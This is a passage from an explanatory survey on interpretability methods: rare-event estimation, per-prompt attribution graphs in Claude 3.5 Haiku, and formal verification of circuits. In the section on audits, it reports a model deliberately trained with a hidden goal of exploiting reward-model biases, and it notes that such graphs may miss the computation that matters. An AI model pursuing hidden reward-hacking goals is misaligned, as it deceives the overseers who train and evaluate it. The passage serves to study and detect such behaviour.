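Some methods can estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to turn up in a random sample. Wu and Hilton tested several on transformers with one, two and four layers. The methods estimated how often a model would rank a particular token first on each of eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings and snippets of Python code. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The models were small enough for Wu and Hilton to determine these probabilities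 by brute force, using about 4.3 billion random prompts for each kind of text. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

The most successful approach was importance sampling, which draws prompts from a new distribution that makes the rare output common and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is a prompt's probability under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one, then

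probability of the output = average over prompts drawn from q of [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × hit(x),

where hit(x) is 1 if the prompt produces the output and 0 otherwise. Suppose one prompt in 100 from the new distribution is a hit, and every hit is ten million times more likely under q than under p. The estimate is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁷, or one in a billion.

Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing the new distribution. The first adjusts the probabilities of the tokens at each position separately, and did better on the smaller models. The second uses the gradient search to change one token at a time and scores the whole prompt, so it can account for interactions between tokens. It did better on the larger models. Both methods need to find prompts that produce the output, so they tend to fail when the search finds none.

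A different method extrapolates from the model's internal activity instead of searching. It records the model's final internal vector on many ordinary prompts and splits each vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines the first part of each vector with the second part of every other, so 65,536 prompts yield about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would produce the chosen token. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

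*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested these methods on the same kinds of text and models. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the output and gave an estimate of exactly zero. This mistake is particularly bad in a safety check because it makes a rare failure look impossible. The original scoring method could not handle zeros, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

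The extrapolation method avoids estimates of zero but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. One likely reason is that it treats the two parts of each vector as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative that breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a large set of vectors drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's real final vectors, and scores each by how close the chosen token is to having the highest logit. It discards vectors that score below a threshold, copies the rest, and shifts the copies randomly without letting their scores fall below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the chosen token has the highest logit. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept in each round. If a tenth are kept in each of nine rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or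 one in a billion.

This method was less biased than the older extrapolation method, but which of them scored better depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates relative to overestimates. The older method tends to guess high, which is an advantage if underestimates are much worse, as they might be when checking for catastrophic failures.

Another weakness of the new method is that, like ablation, it may use vectors that no prompt would produce, because it draws them from a fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, most clearly for hexadecimal strings, to a poor fit in the tails of this distribution.

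Other recent methods deal with longer outputs. According to Parulekar and Liu, Jones and colleagues (2025) use results from a small set of test prompts to forecast how risks grow as deployment expands. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often repeated sampling from a single prompt would produce a harmful response.

One could apply this approach to a circuit by defining the rare event as the model and the circuit disagreeing by more than δ. Importance sampling would need little change, since it requires only a score to guide the search and a way to recognise the event. Extrapolation would be harder to adapt, because it would have to model the final vectors of both networks together.

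The resulting estimate would still depend on the chosen distribution of prompts. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in deployment. But if every string of fourteen GPT-2 tokens is equally likely, a single trigger string has a probability below 10⁻⁶⁵, far below the probabilities of around 10⁻⁹ for the rarest outputs in these experiments. A low probability also doesn't stop someone who already knows the trigger from typing it in.

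## What do circuits traced in today's large models leave out?

Each circuit for GPT-2 small covers a family of similar sentences. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for much larger models that traces a separate circuit for every prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tests it, mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

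### How to trace a circuit for one prompt

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so circuits made of neurons are hard to interpret. The method replaces the neurons with units that are easier to understand:

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Its units are called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training penalises activity, so few features are active on any token, and many of them respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
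2. They run the model on one prompt and compare each MLP layer's real output with the transcoder's reconstruction. The difference goes into the circuit as an error node.
3. They freeze each head's attention pattern, meaning how strongly it attends to each token, along with the scale factors in LayerNorm. Every feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
4. They calculate these contributions. A feature with activation a contributes a × w to a later feature, where w is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The result is an attribution graph, with nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely next tokens.
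5. They prune the nodes and edges that have the least influence on the prediction, and group related features by hand.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

Before pruning, the features and error nodes together give exactly the same output as the real model on the chosen prompt. This match is no evidence for the circuit, because the error nodes correct whatever the features get wrong. Any circuit matches the model when the components outside it keep their normal values. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to that input.

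Ameisen and colleagues ran a harder test on the 18-layer model. They replaced its MLP layers with the transcoder, let attention run normally and left out the error nodes, which hold the part of the MLP outputs that no feature explains. This changed the most likely next token on half of the test prompts. They had chosen prompts where the model was right but less than 80% confident, so the top prediction would probably change less often on ordinary text.

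### Scoring a graph

Two scores, both based on a quantity called influence, measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To calculate influence, researchers take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights of the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. They then multiply the weights along each path from one node to another and add up the products to get the first node's influence on the second.

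The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from the tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.9) = 0.71. The completeness score is higher because it counts the feature's link to the output as explained, even though half of what activated the feature is unknown. This score differs from the subset criterion, which compares the circuit with the model after removing the same components from both.

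Ameisen and colleagues give scores for a graph of "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports scores on 100 prompts for a newer type of transcoder:

| Source | Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt | cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt | separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
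| *Cross-Layer TopK*, 100 prompts | cross-layer | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, 100 prompts | separate for each layer | 0.89 | 0.58 |

The replacement score is lower because losses multiply along a path. If every step gets a fifth of its input from error nodes, a two-step path keeps 64% and a four-step path keeps 41%. Cross-layer transcoders tend to have shorter paths, which helps explain their advantage.

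A replacement score of 0.61 means that 39% of the influence on the output traces back to error nodes. Their share of the winning token's logit may be different, because influence is measured without regard to sign and some of the contributions may cancel.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, and warns against reading it as a measure of whether the transcoder can replace the MLP layers. It tests replacement separately by comparing the predictions of the two whole models. The 50% match in next tokens comes from this kind of comparison.

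These scores don't measure whether a graph helps anyone understand the model. Lindsey and colleagues say this is difficult to quantify, but estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their case studies come from these successes, and they say that even in these cases they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Error nodes

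An error node has edges leading out of it but none leading in. Researchers can see that it affects the answer, but not what it represents or what caused it. In one example, someone uses scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the features behind the refusal came from. They suggest the transcoder does poorly here because the prompt is so unlike typical text. A search for an input that defeats a circuit would tend to produce unusual prompts like this one.

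If we count only the features as the circuit, the error nodes are outside it, and the graph shows them influencing the output. If we count the error nodes too, the circuit leaves out none of the model's MLP layers, because the only way to find the errors on a new prompt is to run every original MLP layer and subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from its output.

### Frozen attention

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traced for this completion shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why an attention head attended to that word. The head probably did so because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" earlier in the prompt.

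Suppose a head contributes α(k) × v to the output, where v is the information it copies and α(k) is how strongly it attends to that information, given a feature k. Once researchers freeze α, changing k has no effect on the output, so the graph has no edge for k's effect. In the real model, k could determine whether the head copies the information at all.

In another example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has very little influence on the answer in the graph. They suspect that "National" mainly affects where heads attend. Their usual intervention experiments wouldn't reveal this, because those experiments hold attention patterns fixed, as the graph does.

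### Features that are off

A feature contributes its activation times its connection weight (a × w), so a feature with zero activation contributes nothing, however strong its connections are. Graphs leave out these inactive features, which are nearly all of the 30 million. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a public library that applies the method to open-weights models. It also calculates effects only for features with non-zero activation.

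An inactive feature can be an important part of explaining a model's answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. Because they are inactive, a graph for a question about Jordan doesn't show them, although the model can answer only because they are off. By changing the activations of such features, Lindsey and colleagues could make the model act as though it didn't know something it knew. The no-influence claim rules out this kind of influence, as long as the domain includes questions about unfamiliar people, where these features are on.

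Researchers can find such features by comparing two prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin". But they have to guess which comparison to make, much as they have to choose which heads to remove when they search for backup heads.

Examining the weights directly doesn't settle whether the omitted components matter. Ameisen and colleagues calculated the direct connections between features, which are the same for every prompt. They found that many of the strongest positive connections joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. They suspect that most of these connections are interference, a side effect of packing millions of features into one residual stream, and have no effect in practice, but they acknowledge that the sample could have missed tokens where the connections do matter. Someone certifying a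 circuit would have to prove that no input in the domain activates both connected features.

### Pruning

Pruning usually removes about nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues show how this affects the completeness score for one acronym prompt, counting the pruned nodes as errors:

| Share of influence to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
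| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

This trade-off is sensible for a diagram that people need to read, but the cutoff is a share of the total, so we can infer little from it about what the removed nodes could do together. Gao and Gao's two dozen brake heads had a large effect as a group even though each had a tiny effect alone. The published diagrams are smaller still, because the researchers also leave out parts they consider necessary but boring, such as features indicating that an arithmetic prompt is about numbers. They chose not to measure how well these reduced circuits explain the output.

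### The next prompt

A new prompt can activate different features even when the answer is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature responded only to some of the contexts in which "during" comes next, so the circuit for one of these prompts would omit features that matter for another.

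They came closest to covering a whole domain with addition. They ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b between 0 and 99, and recorded when each feature was active. This completely describes every feature's activity on that domain, but their map of how the features connect includes only those active on at least ten of the prompts. It also includes only connections that run directly through the residual stream, not through attention heads.

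This domain is small enough to test exhaustively whether the components outside the circuit have any influence. The test would run each prompt with those components set to the values they take on every other prompt in turn, which requires about 100 million runs. Ameisen and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Testing the graphs on the real model

An attribution graph describes the network with the transcoder in it, and that network may work differently from the real model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore checked their graphs by intervening on the real model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers pushed the Dallas features to negative values, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.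 When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

These are good reasons to believe that the Texas features play the role shown in the graph. But some of the agreement is automatic. With attention frozen, an intervention on one feature is almost certain to change the next feature as predicted, because the prediction and the experiment use the same linear connections, so the effects further along are the real test. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations to change the answer, because setting them to zero had too little effect.

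More systematic checks on the 18-layer model ablated the active features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs of features in the same order. In the three examples plotted, relatively few pairs combined a low influence in the graph with a large effect under ablation. This is some evidence that features with little influence in the graph matter little. However, a certificate would have to rule out every pair with a low influence and a large effect, and this test covers neither inactive features nor groups of features.

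Another check compared how the real model and the network with the transcoder and error nodes responded to the same change. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and the sizes of the responses diverged even more than their directions. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so using more features doesn't necessarily better predict the effects of a change in the model.

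### Attempts to fill in the gaps

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention four months later. A head's attention score, before it is converted into a pattern, comes from multiplying a vector at the position doing the attending by a vector at the position it might attend to. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

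score = Σ aᵢ × bⱼ × wᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors,

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of features at the two positions and wᵢⱼ is how strongly the head responds to that pair. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph.

In the example about Aunt Sally, researchers found heads that respond to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they suppressed those features on "Sally" for attention only, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that the other heads had been compensating, as in the Hydra effect. If so, self-repair complicates interventions in a production model just as it does in GPT-2 small.

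The new method also has gaps. It explains the attention scores but does not fully explain the competition between positions that turns them into an attention pattern. It also uses a different kind of feature, so contributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may be specific to the prompt. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to features marking the correct answer, but error nodes prevented them from fully tracing how the model worked out which answer was correct.

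Other papers address parts of the same problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides attention scores among features, and measures how much of each score remains unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. After retraining, 3.4 times fewer heads on average were needed to account for 90% of the attribution.

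*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the original approach to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that accepts images. It still freezes attention and includes only active features, and human experts derive the final circuit from the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates some of the grouping and labelling of features. Because it starts from a finished graph, it can't recover anything the tracing method left out.

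### Use in audits of frontier models

Lindsey and colleagues tried the method on a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. One supposed bias was toward poems followed by a second poem about writing the first. Features related to these biases were active in every conversation with a user. Suppressing them cut the probability of starting the second poem from about 48% to about 12%.

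Another supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the path through the bias features was weak, and several stronger paths to the answer didn't involve those features. But pushing the bias features to negative values changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who dismissed that path because it was weak would have missed a way to change the model's answer.

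Although the audit succeeded, Lindsey and colleagues caution against relying on the method to show that a model is safe. They see a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that matters. They think that finding no problems in a developer's graphs should only slightly reduce suspicion that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic has since used attribution graphs in assessing a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, before release. The model's *System Card* (2026) lists them among several interpretability methods that the company "experimented with" as practical tools for investigating particular behaviours. Anthropic supports its choice of safety standard for the model with other evidence, including automated evaluations, expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks. A graph can help in investigating a behaviour that someone has already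 noticed even if it omits many of the causes, because it only has to identify some of them correctly.

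## What can a formal verifier prove about the components left out?

Interventions on a large model can confirm parts of a circuit, but only on the prompts that researchers try. A neural network verifier is a program that proves statements about a whole region of inputs, including inputs that nobody has run. Hadad and colleagues built a verifier into a search for circuits in small vision networks. The search drops a component only when the verifier proves that the remaining circuit matches the network.

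### How a verifier covers a region

A user gives the verifier a network, a set of allowed inputs and a forbidden kind of output. The verifier tries to prove that no allowed input produces a forbidden output. It returns a proof, a counterexample, or no answer if it runs out of time.

Consider a tiny network from Hadad and colleagues' proofs:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, for x between 0 and 1,

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The first two terms cancel, so y equals x and never exceeds 1. Suppose we forbid any output above 1.1. The crudest verification method tracks only the range of each term. Every term lies between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that y is at most 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, which is too loose to prove anything useful. It doesn't notice that the first two terms always have the same value. But if we cut the region into ten equal pieces, the bound is 1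 − 0.9 + 1 = 1.1 on the last piece and lower on all the others, which completes the proof.

Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines much tighter bounds with this kind of splitting. For networks made of ReLUs and linear steps, verifiers can in principle always find the exact answer, but the problem is NP-hard, so the time required can grow exponentially with the network's size. Hadad and colleagues limited most queries to 45 seconds.

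### Two guarantees and how to check them

In the notation from the start, M(x) is the full model's output and C(x; a) is the circuit's output with its complement held at a. A circuit is input-robust if

|M(z) − C(z; a₀)| ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where a₀ is one fixed substitute, in these experiments zero. It is patching-robust if

|M(xⱼ) − C(xⱼ; a)| ≤ δ for every reference input xⱼ and every a in A(Z),

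where A(Z) contains the values that the complement takes when the network runs on inputs in Z. For classifiers, M and C are the logits that the network and the circuit give to the correct class. Z is a small neighbourhood of an image, consisting of every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel.

A verifier expects one network, but both guarantees compare a network with a circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore stack the two into a single larger network. To check input robustness, they:

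1. make a copy of the network in which every component outside the circuit is stuck at zero;
2. feed the same input to the original and the copy;
3. treat the pair as one network that outputs both sets of logits;
4. forbid any output in which the two logits for the correct class differ by more than δ.

The check for patching robustness runs the original network and its copy on separate inputs. The original runs on an input z, which can be anything in Z, while the copy runs the circuit on a fixed reference input. Extra wires carry the activations of the omitted components from the original into the copy. The verifier must rule out any output where the copy's logit is more than δ from the full model's logit on the reference input, which is calculated in advance. Because the patched values come from a real run of the network on z, the check covers only combinations of activations that can occur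 together.

A stack of three networks can check both guarantees at once. One full network runs on z′ and supplies the patched values, another runs on z and supplies the correct answer, and the circuit also runs on z. The verifier then has to prove that

|M(z) − C(z; a(z′))| ≤ δ for every z in Z and every z′ in Z′,

where a(z′) is what the complement does on z′, and Z′ is a neighbourhood at least as large as Z. With Z′ equal to Z, this is exactly the no-influence claim.

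### Certified circuits compared with sampled ones

The main experiments used four networks. One reads handwritten digits (MNIST), one classifies small photographs (CIFAR-10), one recognises German traffic signs (GTSRB), and one estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). The components in the MNIST network are neurons. In the other three networks, they are convolutional filters, which detect small visual patterns. The final fully connected layers of those three networks always keep running, so the proofs can't show that any part of those layers is unnecessary.

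For each network, Hadad and colleagues searched for at least 100 circuits, each based on three images. The ordinary search checked a circuit only on the three images. The certified search required a proof for the neighbourhoods around them. The verifier then tested whether the circuits from the ordinary search were input-robust too:

| Network | Components | Average size, ordinary search | Share that were robust | Average size, certified search | Average time, certified search |
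|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The ordinary search took less than a third of a second on average. All of the certified circuits were robust by construction, because the search rejects any removal that the verifier can't prove safe. More surprisingly, they had on average only one to three more components than the ordinary circuits.

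On MNIST with ε = 0.01, the certified circuit contained an average of 4.1 neurons that the ordinary circuit lacked, while the ordinary circuit contained only 0.8 that the certified one lacked. The ordinary search therefore found mostly the right neurons but missed some that became necessary after a tiny change to the image.

Many of these failures may not have changed the network's answer. A circuit fails if its logit for the correct class drifts by more than δ, even if that class still has the highest logit. When Hadad and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment but required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary circuits were robust, compared with 19.2% before. Only 6% were robust when all ten logits had to stay within 4 of the full model's.

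They also compared certified patching with the two usual substitutes, zeros and averages. They searched for circuits using each substitute, then asked the verifier whether those circuits would also match the model for every value that the complement could take in the neighbourhood:

| Network | Zero-ablated circuits that passed | Mean-ablated circuits that passed | Average size of certified circuits | Average time, certified search |
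|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 | 176 s |

On CIFAR-10, the certified search was about 50,000 times slower than the search with zero ablation, which took 0.1 seconds. The percentages exclude circuits for which the verifier ran out of time. These were 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases, so the true pass rate for mean ablation there could be anywhere from 23% to 54%.

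A circuit that works when the components outside it are set to zero, or to their average values, often fails when they are set to the values they take when the model runs on some nearly identical image.

### When is it safe to leave out more than one component?

Like ACDC, the search starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, trying to remove one component at a time. This takes one check per component.

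A search like this can stop too early when components' effects cancel each other out. With zero ablation on the exclusive-or network, it would remove only v₆, although v₂ to v₅ could all be removed together.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the search can't end with a circuit that contains a smaller passing circuit if the check is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Suppose the search did end with such a circuit, C. Then C has a component that the smaller circuit lacks. When the search tried to remove that component, everything in the smaller circuit was still present. By monotonicity, the check would have passed and the search would have removed the component, so it could not be in C.

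Zero ablation is not monotonic. In the exclusive-or network, v₁ passes alone, but v₁ and v₂ together fail. The combined check with three stacked networks is monotonic if activations can be recombined freely. This means that if some omitted components take certain values on one input in Z′, and others take certain values on another input, a third input in Z′ must produce both sets of values.

We can see why this is enough by adding a component c to a circuit that passes. Then c computes its own value, while the rest of the complement keeps its values from z′. If that combination can occur on some input in Z′, the proof for the smaller circuit already covers it.

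In the same network, five components had no influence as a group, yet any one of them could flip the output on its own. Some of them always carry the same value as one another, so their activations can't be recombined freely. When activations can be recombined freely, a proof that the whole complement (all the components left out of the circuit) has no influence also covers every component and every subset in it.

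The condition is very hard to meet because the first layer's activations in an ordinary network determine the second layer's. Free recombination would require a second-layer value from one input to occur alongside first-layer values from any other, which is possible only if the second layer is constant on the domain. The MNIST network has layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons, so the theorem can't strictly apply to it unless the later layers are constant. The certificates for its circuits are still valid because the verifier proved each one directly. But there is no guarantee that the circuits are as small as possible, or that the proof of no influence extends to individual omitted neurons.

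If the check is monotonic, blocking sets can also be used to find the smallest valid circuit. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of components whose removal makes any circuit fail. In the two-path OR network, P and Q together form a blocking set. Every valid circuit must contain at least one component from every blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest valid circuit. In the OR network, that is either P or Q alone.

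Finding every blocking set would take too long, so the search in the MNIST network covered only groups of up to three neurons. Even this can take 6,579 queries per image. The smallest collection of neurons that includes a member of every blocking set found gives a lower bound on the size of a valid circuit. If that collection itself passes the check, it is a smallest valid circuit. Across 50 images, the ordinary one-at-a-time search never found a circuit smaller than the bound, and some of its circuits matched the bound.

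### How close does this come to no influence?

Neither guarantee alone proves that the components left out have no influence, because input robustness holds their values fixed and patching robustness holds the circuit's inputs fixed. The combined check lets both vary. In the experiment with the 50 MNIST images, the circuits that passed the combined check fully satisfy the no-influence claim on the domains tested.

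Those domains are very small. The circuit's input could differ from the chosen image by at most 0.01 in each pixel, and the input that supplied the patched values could differ from it by at most 0.012. These differences would be invisible if pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual. The patched values never came from an image of another digit. The patches that made the GPT-2 small circuit answer "them" instead of "Tiffany" came from a sentence about different people, in a different place, with a different object. A language equivalent of the MNIST proof would allow patches only from almost the same sentence.

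The claim can be so weak that an empty circuit passes. This happened for one image, where the search returned a circuit with no components. Every activation then comes from z′, so the patched network outputs M(z′). The check requires only that |M(z) − M(z′)| ≤ 2, meaning that the model's logit for the correct digit doesn't vary by more than 2 near that image. By this standard, all 34 neurons together had no influence there. Hadad and colleagues excluded this case from their results.

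The same effect explains why certified patching sometimes produces smaller circuits than zero ablation. With ε = 0.005, certified MNIST circuits averaged 11.3 neurons, compared with 19.9 for circuits found with zero ablation. The omitted neurons still supplied nearly their usual values, because those values came from a nearly identical image. They may therefore be unsafe to delete, like the earlier component that always adds 5.

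Certifying a circuit over a larger domain leaves fewer components outside it. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε from 0.005 to 0.05 in the MNIST test of input robustness, the average certified circuit grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, leaving only about five of the 34 outside. In TaxiNet, raising ε from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the average from 6.1 filters to 7.9 out of 8, and most circuits were then the whole network. The CIFAR-10 patching circuits also kept most of the network, so each certificate covers the possible influence of only about six filters.

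The tolerance δ matters just as much. In the MNIST test of input robustness, certified circuits needed 22.0 neurons for δ = 0.5 but only 12.3 for δ = 3. For TaxiNet, δ was 0.92, the model's typical error, so the circuit would still pass if the omitted filters shifted the model's estimate by that much.

### What does "certified out" mean?

A different kind of certificate works on larger networks. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that adding or removing a few examples can change which circuit a search finds. Its method labels each component "certified in", "certified out" or undecided, and leaves the undecided ones out of the circuit.

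To assign the labels, they delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is certified in if the search would include it in more than a share τ of such runs, and certified out if the search would omit it in more than τ. These labels then provably stay the same, with 99.9% confidence, for any dataset within r edits of the original, where

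r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log(p), rounded down.

An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. In the vision experiments, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, which gives log(0.55) ÷ log(0.6) ≈ 1.17. The radius r is therefore 1, meaning each label is guaranteed to stay the same after one edit. With larger datasets, the radius was as high as 59.

"Certified out" means that the repeated search would still omit the component after a few changes to its dataset. The certificate therefore has the same blind spots as the search. For example, EAP misses both edges of an OR gate. If it does so on every subsample, the method will certify both edges as out, even though together they carry the entire signal.

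The results show that omitted components can have large effects. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, the full ResNet-101 network was right 7% of the time, while the certified circuits were right 94% of the time with the other channels set to zero. Each circuit was built for one class and tested only on pictures of that class, so part of the improvement may come from a bias towards that class. Even if it does, removing the other channels must have changed the answer on at least 87% of the photographs.

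This doesn't count against the method for its intended purpose of finding circuits that don't depend on the accidents of a dataset. On the sentences about two people, its circuit in GPT-2 small was as accurate as the one from the underlying search, with 13% of the edges instead of 30%. Anani and colleagues distinguish their guarantee from that of Hadad and colleagues, and warn that people could mistake certified explanations for complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

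### Later certificates for language models

Three papers have since applied some form of certification to language models, but each certifies something narrower than no influence.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives statistical guarantees for circuits in GPT-2 small. It measures how much of the behaviour returns when researchers restore a circuit's normal activations during a run on a corrupted prompt. For a 13-head circuit on the sentences about two people, 357 samples were enough to show with 95% confidence that the average recovery is at least 0.95, while a standard method for calculating the bound needed more than 2,000. This is more rigorous than an ordinary faithfulness estimate, but it is still an estimate of an average. Three name mover heads alone also passed a threshold of 0.90, with 110 samples, so passing doesn't show that the heads outside a circuit are idle.

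Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, uses a solver (a program that proves or refutes logical statements) to check circuits exactly on a fixed list of prompts. In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the right quote mark, single or double. For a network the size of GPT-2 small, Somani verified that a circuit with three edges chose the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in the list when every other edge was set to zero.

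However, Somani had modified the GPT-2 network by changing its attention and activation functions, removing LayerNorm and replacing attention heads in the circuit with short programs. On a very similar task with brackets, smaller circuits were repeatedly almost perfect, but the only circuit that was exact on every prompt kept all 144 attention heads, so there were no heads outside it to certify.

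One of the properties that Somani verified could help with proofs about omitted components. Let m be the margin by which the right mark wins, and let u and u′ be the vectors that turn the final residual stream into logits for the two marks. If someone changes every entry of the final residual stream by at most ε, the choice stays the same whenever

m > ε × (|u₁ − u′₁| + |u₂ − u′₂| + …).

On all 1,280 prompts, changing each entry of the final stream by up to ε = 0.01 could not alter which mark the model chooses. In this network, omitted components can affect the choice only by changing that stream, so a proof that their combined effect on each entry stays below 0.01 would show that they cannot change the choice on these prompts. Somani does not claim to have such a proof, or that the network lacks redundant mechanisms.

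In the third paper, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study how far a transcoder's output can be from that of the MLP layer it replaces, which is the gap that error nodes fill in attribution graphs. They also study sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream into features. Like Hadad and colleagues, they run two networks on the same input and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. Their domain is a region that contains every version of a sentence made by replacing words with synonyms.

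Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to prove an upper bound on the largest possible gap, and search for inputs that make it large to get a lower bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the growing gap is not just a result of loose proofs. The gap was generally larger for transcoders than for autoencoders. In the later layers, they consider it arguably too large for meaningful interpretation.

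Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 with the verifier's bounds as part of the objective lowered the proven upper bound by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the autoencoder's 20 most active features that they stay in the top 20 when synonyms replace the original words. GPT-2 itself may be responsible for much of this, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time.

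These proofs cover one layer at a time. Verifiers can't yet carry guaranteed bounds through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from the activations that altered sentences produced there. An activation outside that region could still reach the layer, and the proof would not apply to it.

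## Why have such proofs not reached large language models?

The verifier from Hadad and colleagues certified circuits in networks with at most 72 components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and almost 37,000 MLP neurons, and today's models are far larger. Size is only part of the difficulty. Some questions about circuits are hard for any algorithm, verifiers' bounds get looser as networks get deeper, and a proof must also cover the parts of the network nobody can explain.

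### How hard is it to find or check a circuit?

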